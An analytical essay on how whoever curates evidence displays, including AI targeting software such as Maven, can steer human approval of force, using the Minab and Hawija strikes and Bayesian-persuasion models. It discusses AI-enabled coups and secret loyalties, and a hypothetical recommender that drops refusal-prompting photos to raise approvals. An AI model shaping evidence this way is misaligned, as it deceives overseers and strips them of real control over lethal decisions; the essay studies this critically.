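# How control of the evidence shown to human approvers can decide the use of force

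## How evidence reaches the person who approves force

States and armed groups seldom let the person carrying the weapon decide alone whether to use force. A magistrate signs a warrant before police make an arrest, a board confirms a detention, and a commander approves an air strike. Force here means physical coercion of this kind, and the *approver* is the person or body whose consent the rules require and who may refuse to give it.

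The approver rarely sees the street, the building or the suspect directly. Instead, they see an *evidence display*, a file or screen with data, summaries, scores, a recommendation and a set of options for replying. The *curator* is whoever decides what the display contains and how it looks. This may be an analyst, an agency, a software company or an AI system. In a large organisation, many people share the role, and most of them never meet. A curator has no right to order a strike or an arrest, but can strongly influence whether one happens.

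### AI decision support in 2026

Armies have used computers to help choose targets for decades, but the software now covers far more of the work. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. It began in 2017 as a project for sorting drone video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven now merges radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, lists and ranks possible targets, and suggests which unit and weapon should strike each one. In the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened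 it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

Since late 2024 Maven has also included a large language model, at first Anthropic's Claude. By May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic and recruited other companies, including OpenAI. Accounts differ on what the model does. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate and rank target lists. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the model as an interface that connects Maven's other parts and recommends no targets itself. In both accounts, the model affects what an officer reads. US policy still requires humans to select every target. Other armies are also adopting decision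 support systems. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, review reported systems in Ukraine and Gaza as well as Maven. They use the term "decision support" cautiously, because "support" implies that the software strengthens the human's part in the decision, and it sometimes seems to weaken it.

### One target, from satellite to strike

On the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so the public account relies on what officials have told reporters. The case is still unusually useful for following evidence along the chain, because reporters have traced one crucial fact to the point where it was lost. The failure looks like neglect, and nothing in their accounts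 suggests that anyone doctored the evidence.

In the sequence that Defense One takes from Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, a commander first asks for target options in some scenario. That request already determines which places anyone will examine. Satellites, drones, intercepts and informants then produce far more material than a staff can look at, so software does the initial filtering. In DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, the US Army calls Maven a "digital spotter" for surveillance video. Probasco (2024), who studied how an Army corps developed the system, explains in *Building the Tech Coalition* that it highlights images for analysts to review and lets users pick which algorithms to run. Analysts may well never open an image that no algorithm highlights. Soldiers also told Probasco's team that one algorithm got worse as the weather shifted. They noticed the problem and had developers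 on hand to improve the algorithm, but a commander looking at the resulting marks on a map would have had a harder time noticing it.

Next, somebody turns the imagery into a database entry that gives the location a category. The entry for the Minab building read, in effect, "Iranian naval facility". That had been true until some point from 2013 to 2016, when a fence separated the building from the military base it had belonged to. In 2019 an American analyst spotted the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the entry. Whoever decided which databases would feed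 which kept the analyst's note from the commanders, apparently without intending to.

In a step called nomination, the intelligence staff use the database to draw up a ranked list of thousands of possible targets, along with a no-strike list of places such as schools. The people who set the ranking criteria decide which possible targets a busy commander sees first. Vetting, which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, is meant to catch bad entries at this stage. The Pentagon's manual on target development, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), sets a timeframe for expedited vetting. But vetting is optional, and The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone began it for the Iran targets.

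One later report complicates the account of a commander whom the system failed to inform. Three sources told CNN that the target-development platform carried warnings that intelligence was out of date, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, the platform showed somebody an accurate warning, but the person who approved the strike may not have seen it, since the people who develop targets and the people who approve them don't necessarily see the same information.

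A specialist then matches the candidate target to a munition, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners add the list to a war plan. Much of the resulting file consists of numbers. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, lists casualty estimates, blast-radius calculations and matrices that score the risk to civilians, and worries that they crowd out the judgment they are supposed to inform. Errors in the original target entry also carry over into these numbers. If a school is listed as a naval facility, the estimate of civilian deaths will not count its pupils. Some of the numbers also determine who approves the strike. Under the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a strike with an expected civilian toll above a set figure has to go to a higher authority. An estimate that is too low can therefore reassure the approver and keep the case from reaching a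 more senior one.

Reviewers recheck targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that an anomaly at this stage would normally have prompted a closer analysis comparing new satellite images of the target with old ones. Reviewers with only the outdated information had little reason to request one, because they saw a properly labelled military site on a list that military lawyers had scrutinised.

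Design choices also shape this final display. Probasco notes that Maven can restrict data and change the interface according to a user's role or clearance, so two officers may see different information about the same target. Designers also decide which responses the screen offers, and a screen with only "approve" and "reject" buttons encourages less inquiry than one with a third button for requesting new imagery. The company that maintains the software influences all of these choices. Speed also matters. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes an exercise in which even the special review for sensitive targets could run through the software within two hours.

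After approval, operations staff issue orders to the units, the units carry out the strike, and a report of the results comes back. That report mostly covers whether the weapon hit and whether the target is out of action. Klare writes that Maven can review such damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. A report that the building at Minab was destroyed would have been accurate but would not have corrected the error. The correction came from outside the chain, through satellite imagery and social media posts that anyone could examine.

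How far AI was to blame is still in dispute. In March officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the human analysts who had compiled the lists. By September officials involved in the internal review were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays that finding, but its headline greatly overstates it by naming only AI. The September account probably deserves more weight because its sources were closer to the investigation.

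Evidence for arrests and detentions passes through the same stages, with simpler technology. An informant talks for an hour, and the handler writes a half-page summary. An investigator copies two sentences of it into an application, and a magistrate reads them next to a recommendation to detain. The handler's summary may already have left out the informant's hesitations and the fact that the informant was paid to talk.

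### The right to decide and control over the decision

Economists' standard terms for this situation are *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, effective control over what happens. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish the two in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look identical until someone studies them. At least one would be disastrous, so an uninformed superior would rather do nothing than pick at random.

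Each of them can put effort into finding out. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability $E$, the subordinate with probability $e$, and more effort costs more. A superior who learns the facts picks her own favourite, worth $B$ to her. If she learns nothing and he does, he recommends *his* favourite. With probability $\alpha$ that is her favourite too, and otherwise it is worth nothing to her. She can't tell which, but accepting beats doing nothing, so she accepts. Before the cost of her effort she can expect

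$$E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

The second term covers the cases in which the subordinate effectively decides, which occur with probability $(1-E)e$. The superior still has the right to refuse in these cases, but she goes along because, given what she knows, she has no better option.

For example, if the subordinate is informed 80% of the time, a superior who learns the facts in half her cases leaves the real decision to him in 40% of them. If her caseload grows until she learns the facts in only a tenth of her cases, his share rises to 72%, even though no rule has changed. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and commanders face plenty of both at 340 targets a day.

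This arrangement need not be bad. A subordinate whose recommendations are usually accepted has more reason to do the research, and Aghion and Tirole treat that added initiative as what the superior gets in exchange for losing control. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on $\alpha$, the chance that the two want the same thing. Approving on trust does little harm when the curator shares the approver's aims. But approving force is riskier than the decisions in the model, for two reasons. The model's superior knows $\alpha$, whereas a commander or a judge may badly misjudge how far a curator's aims match their own. And a superior who approves a mismatched recommendation in the model merely gains nothing, whereas a mistaken strike kills people.

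### Why people want a human who can refuse

Part of the case for a human veto is legal. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage, and Dorsey stresses that humans remain responsible for that judgment. Under a 2023 US directive, designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must leave the people who command and operate them room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. But software that recommends targets is not a weapon, and in *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, finds a regulatory gap around the use of AI in developing targets. Another reason for the veto is the hope that a person will catch the machine's mistakes.

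The political case is older and concerns abuse of power more than mistakes. Someone who wants to seize or abuse power needs other people to carry out the orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 officers of the KGB's Alfa unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, that this dependence spreads power through a society, and that sufficiently capable AI would remove it. A leader whose drones, robots and administrative systems obeyed one person would have far fewer people to persuade. Forethought also considers systems with secret loyalties, which would obey someone other than their apparent master. It has in mind AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025, and it doesn't expect such obedience by default,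 since there will be pressure to make military systems follow the law. But it worries that leaders will push for personal obedience instead, and that some will succeed.

The number of people in the chain is already falling. Probasco reports that the Army corps used Maven and roughly 20 people to match the performance of the most efficient targeting cell in US military history, which had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 Iraq war. Most of the 2,000 had no veto, but they handled the evidence, and any of them might have noticed something odd and said so. Army leaders hope eventually to make a thousand targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people split those decisions evenly and each decided alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

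As machines replace the soldiers, police and staff who could once refuse, more depends on the few humans who still have to consent. A soldier ordered to fire into a crowd can see the crowd, but an approver sees a display that the person giving the orders may control. A veto also gives no protection if the approver shares the ruler's aims or if the force never comes up for approval. Besides vetoes, Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

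Some specialists doubt that the presence of an approver shows very much. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told members of the US Congress at a hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said the person who presses it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. DiNapoli would drop the phrase "human in the loop" because it sets no standard for the quality of the human's involvement and draws attention away from the people upstream, such as those who left the 2019 note on Minab in a tool that did not feed into any target list.

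## When an approval counts as captured

An approval is *captured* when a curator obtains it by shaping the evidence display and the approver would have refused on a fair view of the available evidence. Many things lead approvers to consent when they should have refused, and most involve no manipulation. At Minab, for instance, nobody seems to have arranged the evidence to win a commander's consent.

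### Comparing the real display with a fair one

The definition works as a counterfactual test. Let $E$ be all the evidence the curator's side held at the moment of the request, $D$ the display the approver saw, and $F$ a fair display of $E$. Write $A$ for the approver's decision as a function of what she sees. Her approval is captured if

$$A(D)=\text{approve},\qquad A(F)=\text{refuse},$$

and the curator used $D$ instead of $F$ because of that difference.

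$A$ describes one particular approver, with her own knowledge, caution and reading of the law. The same omission can therefore capture a strict person's approval but make no difference to a lenient colleague's. "Refuse" must include sending a request back, because if a fair display would have led her to insist on a different hour or a smaller bomb, she would have refused the request as it stood.

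$E$ includes evidence held by anyone on the curator's side, even people who had no part in writing the summary. Otherwise an agency could escape the test by keeping inconvenient evidence from whoever writes its applications. $E$ excludes evidence that nobody on that side held. For example, if none of them knew there was a child in the house, a fair display could not have included that fact.

The condition about the curator's reason separates capture from accident. A human curator's reason is usually an intention, but for software "reason" has to be read more loosely. Suppose a vendor tunes a recommendation system to raise the share of recommendations that officers accept, and the system starts leaving out the kind of photograph that tends to precede a refusal. Nobody at the company planned this, but the photographs are missing because leaving them out brings approvals, which is enough for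 capture.

US courts apply a similar test to search warrants. Under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, a defendant can challenge a warrant by showing that the police included a false statement in the application knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The judge removes the false statement and checks whether the rest still amounts to probable cause. Many lower courts treat omissions the same way, by adding the missing facts. These courts ask whether a judge could lawfully have issued the warrant on the corrected application, whereas capture depends on what the actual approver would have done. The courts' test is easier to prove, but it misses cases where the approver, given the corrected evidence, would have used their freedom to refuse a lawful request.

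### What a fair view would be

Every display leaves things out, so omission alone can't make a display unfair. Showing everything can also hide important evidence. An approver with ten minutes to read 4,000 pages will miss the page that matters, and a curator who wants her to miss it may well send them all. Showing each kind of evidence in proportion to its volume can have the same effect. If 40 hours of drone video show an empty yard and 30 seconds show children crossing it, a proportionate summary would hardly mention the children.

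A better standard counts a display as fair if it leads the approver to the decision she would reach after studying all of $E$, with enough time and competent help. The curator may then omit as much as he likes, provided that the omitted material as a whole would not have changed her decision. It has to be judged as a whole because anyone could later pick the most alarming items out of a large archive and claim that she would have refused if she had seen them.

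This standard allows some secrecy. A handler can withhold an informant's name as long as the magistrate learns that the police pay the informant and that two of the informant's last five tips were wrong.

Asking what the approver would have done with a fair display doesn't always settle whether her approval was captured. A summary has to describe the person in the doorway somehow, and "military-age male" and "boy of about seventeen" may both be accurate. If the choice between them would change her decision, the question has no single answer. Investigators also can't rerun the decision, so they have to estimate what she would have done from what she refused on other occasions, the rules she worked under and what she says later, when hindsight will affect her memory. Often they can conclude only that she would probably have refused, or that she might have.

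The approver cannot apply the test at the time of approval, because she would need to see $E$ and has only the display. Findings of capture therefore tend to come later, from a court or inquiry that can obtain both the display and the evidence behind it.

### Approvals that resemble capture

Suppose a detective asks a magistrate for a warrant to raid a flat at dawn. An informant has told him that the tenant keeps guns there, but a police surveillance log shows that the tenant moved out three weeks ago and a family with small children moved in. The detective knows the magistrate would refuse if she read the log, so he leaves it out. She signs, and her approval counts as captured. It might not count as captured if the facts were slightly different.

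In a case of honest error, another unit has filed the log under a misspelt street name and the detective never finds it. The magistrate would still have refused the warrant if she had seen the log, and the family suffers the same raid, but nobody shaped the file to get her signature. The distinction is less clear if the detective suspects that a log exists and deliberately doesn't search for it. That counts as capture, because he is keeping unfavourable evidence out of the file to get the warrant.

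Now suppose the log is in the file, on page two under a plain heading, but the magistrate has 30 applications to clear before lunch, so she reads only page one and signs. She approved this one because she was rushed, which the court could fix by giving her fewer cases. But if the detective knows that she reads only first pages and therefore moves the log to page nine, he has captured her approval even though he omitted nothing.

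A magistrate reads the log and thinks the raid is unjustified, but she signs anyway because this squad has always been right before and she doesn't feel entitled to overrule it. She already held the view a fair file would have given her, so a better file would not have helped.

Open persuasion is different again. The detective includes the log but argues against it, saying that the old tenant still has a key and that a neighbour saw him carry in a long bag on Tuesday. The magistrate weighs this and agrees. The detective chose his arguments to get her signature, and he may even be wrong about the bag, but she could examine his reasons next to the evidence against them.

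A magistrate may also want what the detective wants. Suppose she has decided that the tenant's gang must be broken whatever the harm to the neighbours, and would sign even with the log in front of her. If the detective hides the log anyway, he has tried to deceive her, but he hasn't captured her approval, because a fair view of the evidence would not have led her to refuse. Since showing her the log would not protect the family, they need a different magistrate.

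A curator can also cultivate one of these weaknesses and exploit it later. For example, a squad can earn an approver's trust by submitting ninety-nine accurate applications, then get a doctored hundredth signed with little scrutiny.

### Does the curator hold the check?

The worry about capture rests on a short argument:

1. A veto checks the use of force only if it responds to the facts of the case.
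2. The approver learns those facts through the evidence display.
3. The curator controls the display.
4. So the curator holds the check.

The conclusion also assumes that the curator can predict how the approver will react. A detective who has no idea what makes this magistrate refuse can't steer her reliably, however much of the file he controls. In practice, curators see many decisions by the same approver and learn what makes her refuse.

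A veto can reduce the use of force without responding to the facts. An approver who tossed a coin would halve the number of raids, and a slow one would also reduce it. But the coin would stop justified and unjustified raids equally often, and most people want a veto to stop the unjustified ones. More importantly, an approver can refuse because of the kind of act involved. The Alfa officers who would not storm the Russian parliament in 1991 didn't need an accurate file on who was inside, because they knew enough from the order itself. To prevent such a refusal, a curator would have to disguise what the order was. A veto is therefore more reliable for stopping flagrant abuse than for sorting good targets from bad ones at 340 a day.

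Approvers bring background knowledge to a case, so the claim that they learn the facts through the display is too strong as it stands. A magistrate who has lived in a city for thirty years knows that the street on the application is a crowded market on Saturdays, whatever the file contains. Such knowledge helps approvers notice when the display conflicts with it. It helps much less with recent local facts, such as who moved into a flat three weeks ago, and those facts often decide a case.

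Approvers can also refuse when they are unsure, which is a good safeguard if they can tell that the evidence is thin. But a blank space under "occupants" would prompt questions, so a competent curator will fill it with an entry such as "one adult male" that prompts none. An approver could respond by distrusting files that look complete, though how much that helps depends on how likely the curator is to be withholding something. If she became too distrustful, she would refuse nearly every request, and her superiors would replace her or send the requests to someone else.

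Curators seldom control the whole display, because forms require certain entries, colleagues ask questions, and an approver can pick up the telephone. But a curator only needs to control the one item that would lead to a refusal. A second source of that item weakens his control if he can't influence it. Sometimes a secrecy rule or a missing link between two databases determines what the display contains. Nobody then controls the check, but the approver still can't base a refusal on facts that the display leaves out.

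When the facts that would lead an approver to refuse are specific to the case, reach her only through one curator, and leave no visible gap if omitted, that curator can obtain approvals she would otherwise have withheld. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the curator then has real authority over those cases.

### The Hawija strike

Just after midnight on 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a group of warehouses in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where the Islamic State group was building car bombs. Explosives inside the warehouses caused a second, much larger blast that wrecked the surrounding industrial zone and part of an adjacent neighbourhood. At least 70 civilians died. The definition of capture is hard to apply here. The Dutch could have refused the strike, and the American side knew a relevant fact that they did not, but it is doubtful that anyone was steering their decision.

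A US-led coalition developed the targets and assigned them to its members. Officers called red card holders could refuse a target on behalf of the Netherlands. The formal red card holder was the commander of the Dutch detachment in Jordan, who had delegated the task to two pilots at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar. According to the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), the Dutch commission of inquiry chaired by Winnie Sorgdrager, these pilots checked each proposed strike against the law of armed conflict and the Dutch rules of engagement. They could accept a strike themselves if the coalition expected no civilian deaths. Otherwise they had to refuse or consult their superiors.

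The coalition had watched the site since December 2014, and its planners knew early on that three residential neighbourhoods lay in a half-circle around it. When the American intelligence agencies endorsed the target, the CIA confirmed it from four human sources and noted a potential for collateral damage because of the "adjacent residential neighbourhood". The first plan used five 500-pound bombs, and its casualty estimate exceeded the coalition's limit of zero. Planners switched to one 500-pound bomb and five lighter precision bombs, which lowered the estimate to one death, a guard, in a daytime strike and none at night.

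Much less of this reached the Dutch. The papers for the coalition board that considered the target on 29 May listed only warehouses, to the east and west, under "collateral concerns". One red card holder told the commission that nobody disclosed where intelligence came from, and that he could not recall any mention of the CIA in a target discussion. He believed there was no residential area within a few hundred metres of the target. The pilots' strike file recorded six detections of home-made explosives but did not show the residential areas. One pilot said he learned where the homes were only from the American damage assessment after the attack.

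The holders still had some influence. The first version of the file set the attack for 21:00. One holder objected that people go outside around then to cool off, and there was also talk of a mosque whose worshippers would walk home through the industrial zone. The American planner resisted at first, because a later attack meant rearranging the tanker aircraft, but then gave in, and the attack was moved to 23:58.

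This illustrates the reply from background knowledge. The holders knew something about hot evenings in Iraq and corrected the plan without any help from the display. But they didn't know who slept in the zone. The commission thinks they could have known, because a well-prepared detachment should have known that people live as well as work in such places. The commission also thinks it very plausible that displaced families were sheltering in buildings near the target, and the International Organization for Migration had publicly reported displaced people in the area.

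### Capture or dependence?

There is some reason to think the holders would have refused the plan, or at least sent it back, if they had seen the CIA's comment and a map of the neighbourhoods. They had already objected to a plan that endangered people out for some air. One holder recalled that the Dutch had turned down an attack on a chlorine gas plant because the estimate allowed for civilian deaths. In May 2015 the detachment recorded another mission that did not go ahead after extra video showed civilians near the target. The Dutch seem to have used their veto when evidence of civilians reached them.

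The evidence that the holders would have approved the target anyway is at least as strong. The casualty estimate for a night attack would still have been zero, and the CIA had endorsed the target in the same assessment that mentioned the neighbourhood. Planners could have answered that they had already chosen lighter bombs, although the commission couldn't establish whether the neighbourhoods had influenced that choice. The American commander approved the target knowing that there were homes nearby and that the intelligence was limited. The commission judged that he consciously took a risk because of the harm the car bombs could do. The test concerns what the holders would have done, so his decision can't stand in for theirs, but it shows that a military officer could see the fuller evidence and still approve.

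The commission's main conclusion further weakens the case for capture. The intelligence services had missed how much explosive the warehouses held, and that quantity caused the second blast. As far as anyone has shown, nobody on the American side knew the quantity, so it is not part of $E$ and a fair display would have lacked it too. The Dutch cabinet pointed out in its formal reply (Kabinet, 2025) that the report does not conclude that a better Dutch position would have changed the outcome. A fuller file would probably have prompted more questions and perhaps a call to The Hague. It might also have led to a refusal, but nobody has shown that it would have.

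The condition about the curator's reason fails more clearly. The CIA's comment was restricted to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The commission concluded that nobody deliberately kept it from the Dutch, and found nothing in the American investigations to suggest that the planners had doubts about the strike. The comment was withheld under a general secrecy rule, which would presumably also have applied to a comment that strengthened the case for attacking. The verdict would change if a message showed that a planner had left out the neighbourhoods because the Dutch might refuse, or if officials had, over many strikes, waived the secrecy rule for reasons to attack but enforced it for reasons to refuse.

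*Dependence* describes Hawija better than *capture*. An approver is dependent when she can't judge the evidence herself and has to take the curator's word for it. She is in that position before any request arrives, even if the curator is honest and never takes advantage of it. She would also have trouble telling an honest curator from a dishonest one who could exploit her dependence. The detachment commander told the commission that when the Americans considered a target good enough, the Netherlands would carry out the attack.

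The problem was visible from the start. An addendum to the report of the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) describes an October 2014 message in which a Dutch officer in Qatar said he had to trust the collateral damage estimate for a strike because he was not allowed to see it. That same month, the head of Dutch military intelligence wrote that Dutch personnel at the coalition's headquarters could not see the underlying data. The service's proposals to strengthen its position required dozens of extra posts and several million euros. The government had already told parliament how many troops it would send, and the improvements came only in 2016 and later. The addendum concludes that, until then, the Dutch legal check on each strike rested on trust in American intelligence.

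Some of this dependence was avoidable. The red card holders in Qatar worked without a lawyer or an intelligence officer at hand, and until May 2015 a single holder worked about 16 hours a day with no days off. The lawyer was based in Jordan, originally because of Five Eyes restrictions, which the Americans partly lifted in February 2015. In May the ministry decided to move the post to Qatar, but the lawyer only started there in late June, some weeks after the strike. Denmark had sent a red card holder, a lawyer and an intelligence officer from the beginning. A Danish officer told the commission that when the Danes refused a mission, it was usually because their intelligence officer had judged the intelligence too poor. The Danish practice suggests that although approvers can refuse when they are unsure, they need someone with them who can recognise weak intelligence.

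### The missing footage

Applying the test afterwards requires the records, and at Hawija they were hard to get. A Dutch F-16 filmed the damage the morning after the strike. The commission began asking for this footage in 2021, and in 2022 the defence ministry replied that someone had recorded over it. The ministry found the footage in March 2025, two months after the commission published its report. It showed the flattened industrial zone and the destruction in the neighbourhood beside it.

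A week after the strike, the defence minister of the time watched an edited video lasting 2 minutes and 17 seconds. It included fragments of the morning footage but left out the damage to the neighbourhoods. The commission calls the editing selective and says the detachment made the video for publicity. The minister saw it after the attack, so it could not have captured the approval. But it shows that officials who have to answer for a strike may depend on a display as much as those who approve the strike. The commission also concluded that ministry staff had obstructed its fact-finding.

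The Dutch defence minister told parliament that two other inquiries had reached milder conclusions (Minister van Defensie, 2026). A commission under Harm Brouwer found no sign that anyone had withheld the footage on purpose. It blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and poor organisation, and said the detachment had compiled the short video for the American damage assessment. The second inquiry cleared the detachment commander, who had not recorded suspected civilian deaths in his report on the mission. He had telephoned the ministry within hours about possible deaths, and his written report followed the usual practice of recording only established facts. Of more than 500 such reports, one mentioned suspected civilian casualties.

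Brouwer's commission traced the footage step by step, so its account of why the footage went missing is probably more reliable. But Sorgdrager's complaint is broader, covering years of slow and incorrect answers about many kinds of records. The absence of bad intent over one video doesn't refute it.

### The new approval team

By the time Dutch F-16s rejoined the coalition in 2018, the Netherlands had changed how it approved strikes. An officer called the National Approval Authority now decided, with advice from specialists such as a pilot, a lawyer and an intelligence officer. The Dutch cabinet explains that a red card holder could only block a strike, whereas the new authority has to consent to each one. So an attack can no longer go ahead merely because an overworked officer didn't object.

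The cabinet has promised to make such teams standard on relevant missions, with at least legal and intelligence expertise. It has also promised that targeting specialists in the Netherlands will help them assess what allies provide. This should reduce haste and deference, and an intelligence officer can ask why a file on a target in a town shows no homes. But the team will still work largely from other countries' intelligence, and the cabinet considers some dependence unavoidable in a coalition. It wants the team to sit where the relevant information comes together, which will depend on the mission and on whether the allies agree.

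## What selective display does to a rational approver

An approver who knows that a curator wants her consent can discount what he shows her. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with salesmen, company managers and prosecutors in mind. Their results suggest that discounting protects her only under conditions that people who approve force often lack. In the best-known example, a man who never lies gets twice as many approvals as the facts justify from a woman who reasons perfectly and knows what he is doing.

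### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. He must then, by law, report the full result.

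If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because a 30% chance of guilt is less than half. If it always reveals the truth, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that an incriminating result is right half the time, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60.

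She does this knowing that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Each conviction meets her own standard given what she knows about that defendant, even though the total number of convictions looks absurd.

The judge revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when evidence arrives. Under this rule, the prosecutor's only constraint is that her belief in guilt, averaged over all the results she might see, must equal the 30% she started with. She ends up at 50% for 60 defendants and at zero for the other 40, and $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$. The prosecutor can't raise that average, but he can choose how her suspicion is spread across the defendants. He loses no convictions by clearing 40 of them completely, since she would have acquitted them anyway, and doing so lets him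 raise her belief in the guilt of the other 60 to the level she requires.

### One hundred nominated cases

Suppose an agency nominates 100 people for arrest, and 30 of the cases meet the legal standard. The approver consents only if the probability that a case meets the standard is at least 0.5, which is her *approval threshold*. An approval is rightful if the case meets the standard and wrongful if it doesn't. The curator wants as many approvals as he can get.

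He also chooses a display rule, which determines what she sees for each kind of case. For example, his software might give every suspect's phone a detailed score for how closely its movements resemble a courier's, while her screen shows only whether the phone is a "pattern match". The curator sets the score at which that flag appears. If he sets it high enough to separate the two groups cleanly, she approves 30 cases, all rightfully. If he lowers it until the flag also appears for 30 of the other 70 people, she approves 60 cases, half of them wrongfully.

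If a wrongful approval does as much harm, by her standards, as a rightful one does good, the 30 bad arrests cancel out the 30 good ones, and she would have done equally well by refusing everything. The evidence could have given her a benefit equal to 30 rightful arrests, but the curator's choice of how to show it removes all of that benefit.

A careless auditor would miss the problem in her record, because all 40 of her refusals are correct. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, when the curator's best rule leads the approver to the answer he likes least, she is certain that it is right, but when it leads her to consent, she is normally only just willing. They also show that he never wants to gather more evidence afterwards, because another look at a flagged suspect could only lose him an approval, and another look at an unflagged one couldn't win him any.

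The 30 rightful approvals do not meet the definition of capture, because the approver would have given them on a fair view of the evidence. The 30 wrongful ones count as captured if the curator's side has the detailed scores or chose a blunt test to avoid having them. So the approver may know that half her approvals are captured but be unable to tell which ones.

### Stricter and laxer approvers

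The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let $p$ be the share of nominated cases that meet the standard and $t$ the approval threshold, with $p$ below $t$. Suppose the curator gets a share $a$ of all cases approved. She consents only when the probability is at least $t$, so at least $ta$ of all cases must be both approved and rightful. But only $p$ of them are rightful, so

$$ta \le p, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad a \le \frac{p}{t}.$$

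The curator reaches this limit by flagging every rightful case and then adding others until the probability behind the flag falls to exactly $t$. Wrongful approvals are what remains after subtracting the rightful ones:

$$\frac{p}{t}-p=\frac{p(1-t)}{t}.$$

Every rightful case therefore gives cover to $(1-t)/t$ wrongful ones. At a threshold of 0.5 that is one each, and at 0.9 it takes nine rightful cases to get one wrongful case through. With 30 rightful cases in 100, the curator's best results are:

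| Approval threshold | Approvals | Rightful | Wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.9 | about 33 | 30 | about 3 |

In the top row, the approver would consent on the nomination alone, so the curator does best by showing her nothing. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) makes the same point about a prosecutor, who gains nothing by presenting evidence if the judge would convict without it. A curator therefore has the least reason to inform an approver who already trusts his nominations.

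A stricter approver makes far fewer wrongful approvals, but by her own standards she still gains nothing from the display. A threshold of 0.9 makes sense for someone who thinks a wrongful approval does nine times as much harm as a rightful one does good. If each rightful approval does one unit of good, her 30 rightful approvals do 30 units of good, and her three and a third wrongful ones do nine units of harm each, also 30 in total. The good and harm cancel at every threshold above $p$, because the curator always stops at the point where the approver is indifferent.

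The third column of the table is more encouraging, because a stricter standard loses no rightful approvals. Normally it would mean rejecting some good cases for lack of proof, but here the curator responds by showing more evidence. An approver whose own values imply a threshold of 0.5 would therefore gain a lot by binding herself to 0.9, which would prevent about 27 wrongful approvals. However, a file at 0.6 looks worth approving once it is on her desk, so she would probably need a rule or a superior to hold her to the stricter figure. The stricter threshold also works only if better evidence exists. If the best material anyone can collect never takes a case above 0.8, a threshold of 0.9 blocks every approval.

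### What the approver has to know

The figure of 60 depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the approver and the curator agree that 30% of nominations meet the standard, and that she has no source of information besides him. An independent check on flagged cases would change the arithmetic. It also assumes that she knows the display rule and that he can't depart from it when he sees a particular case.

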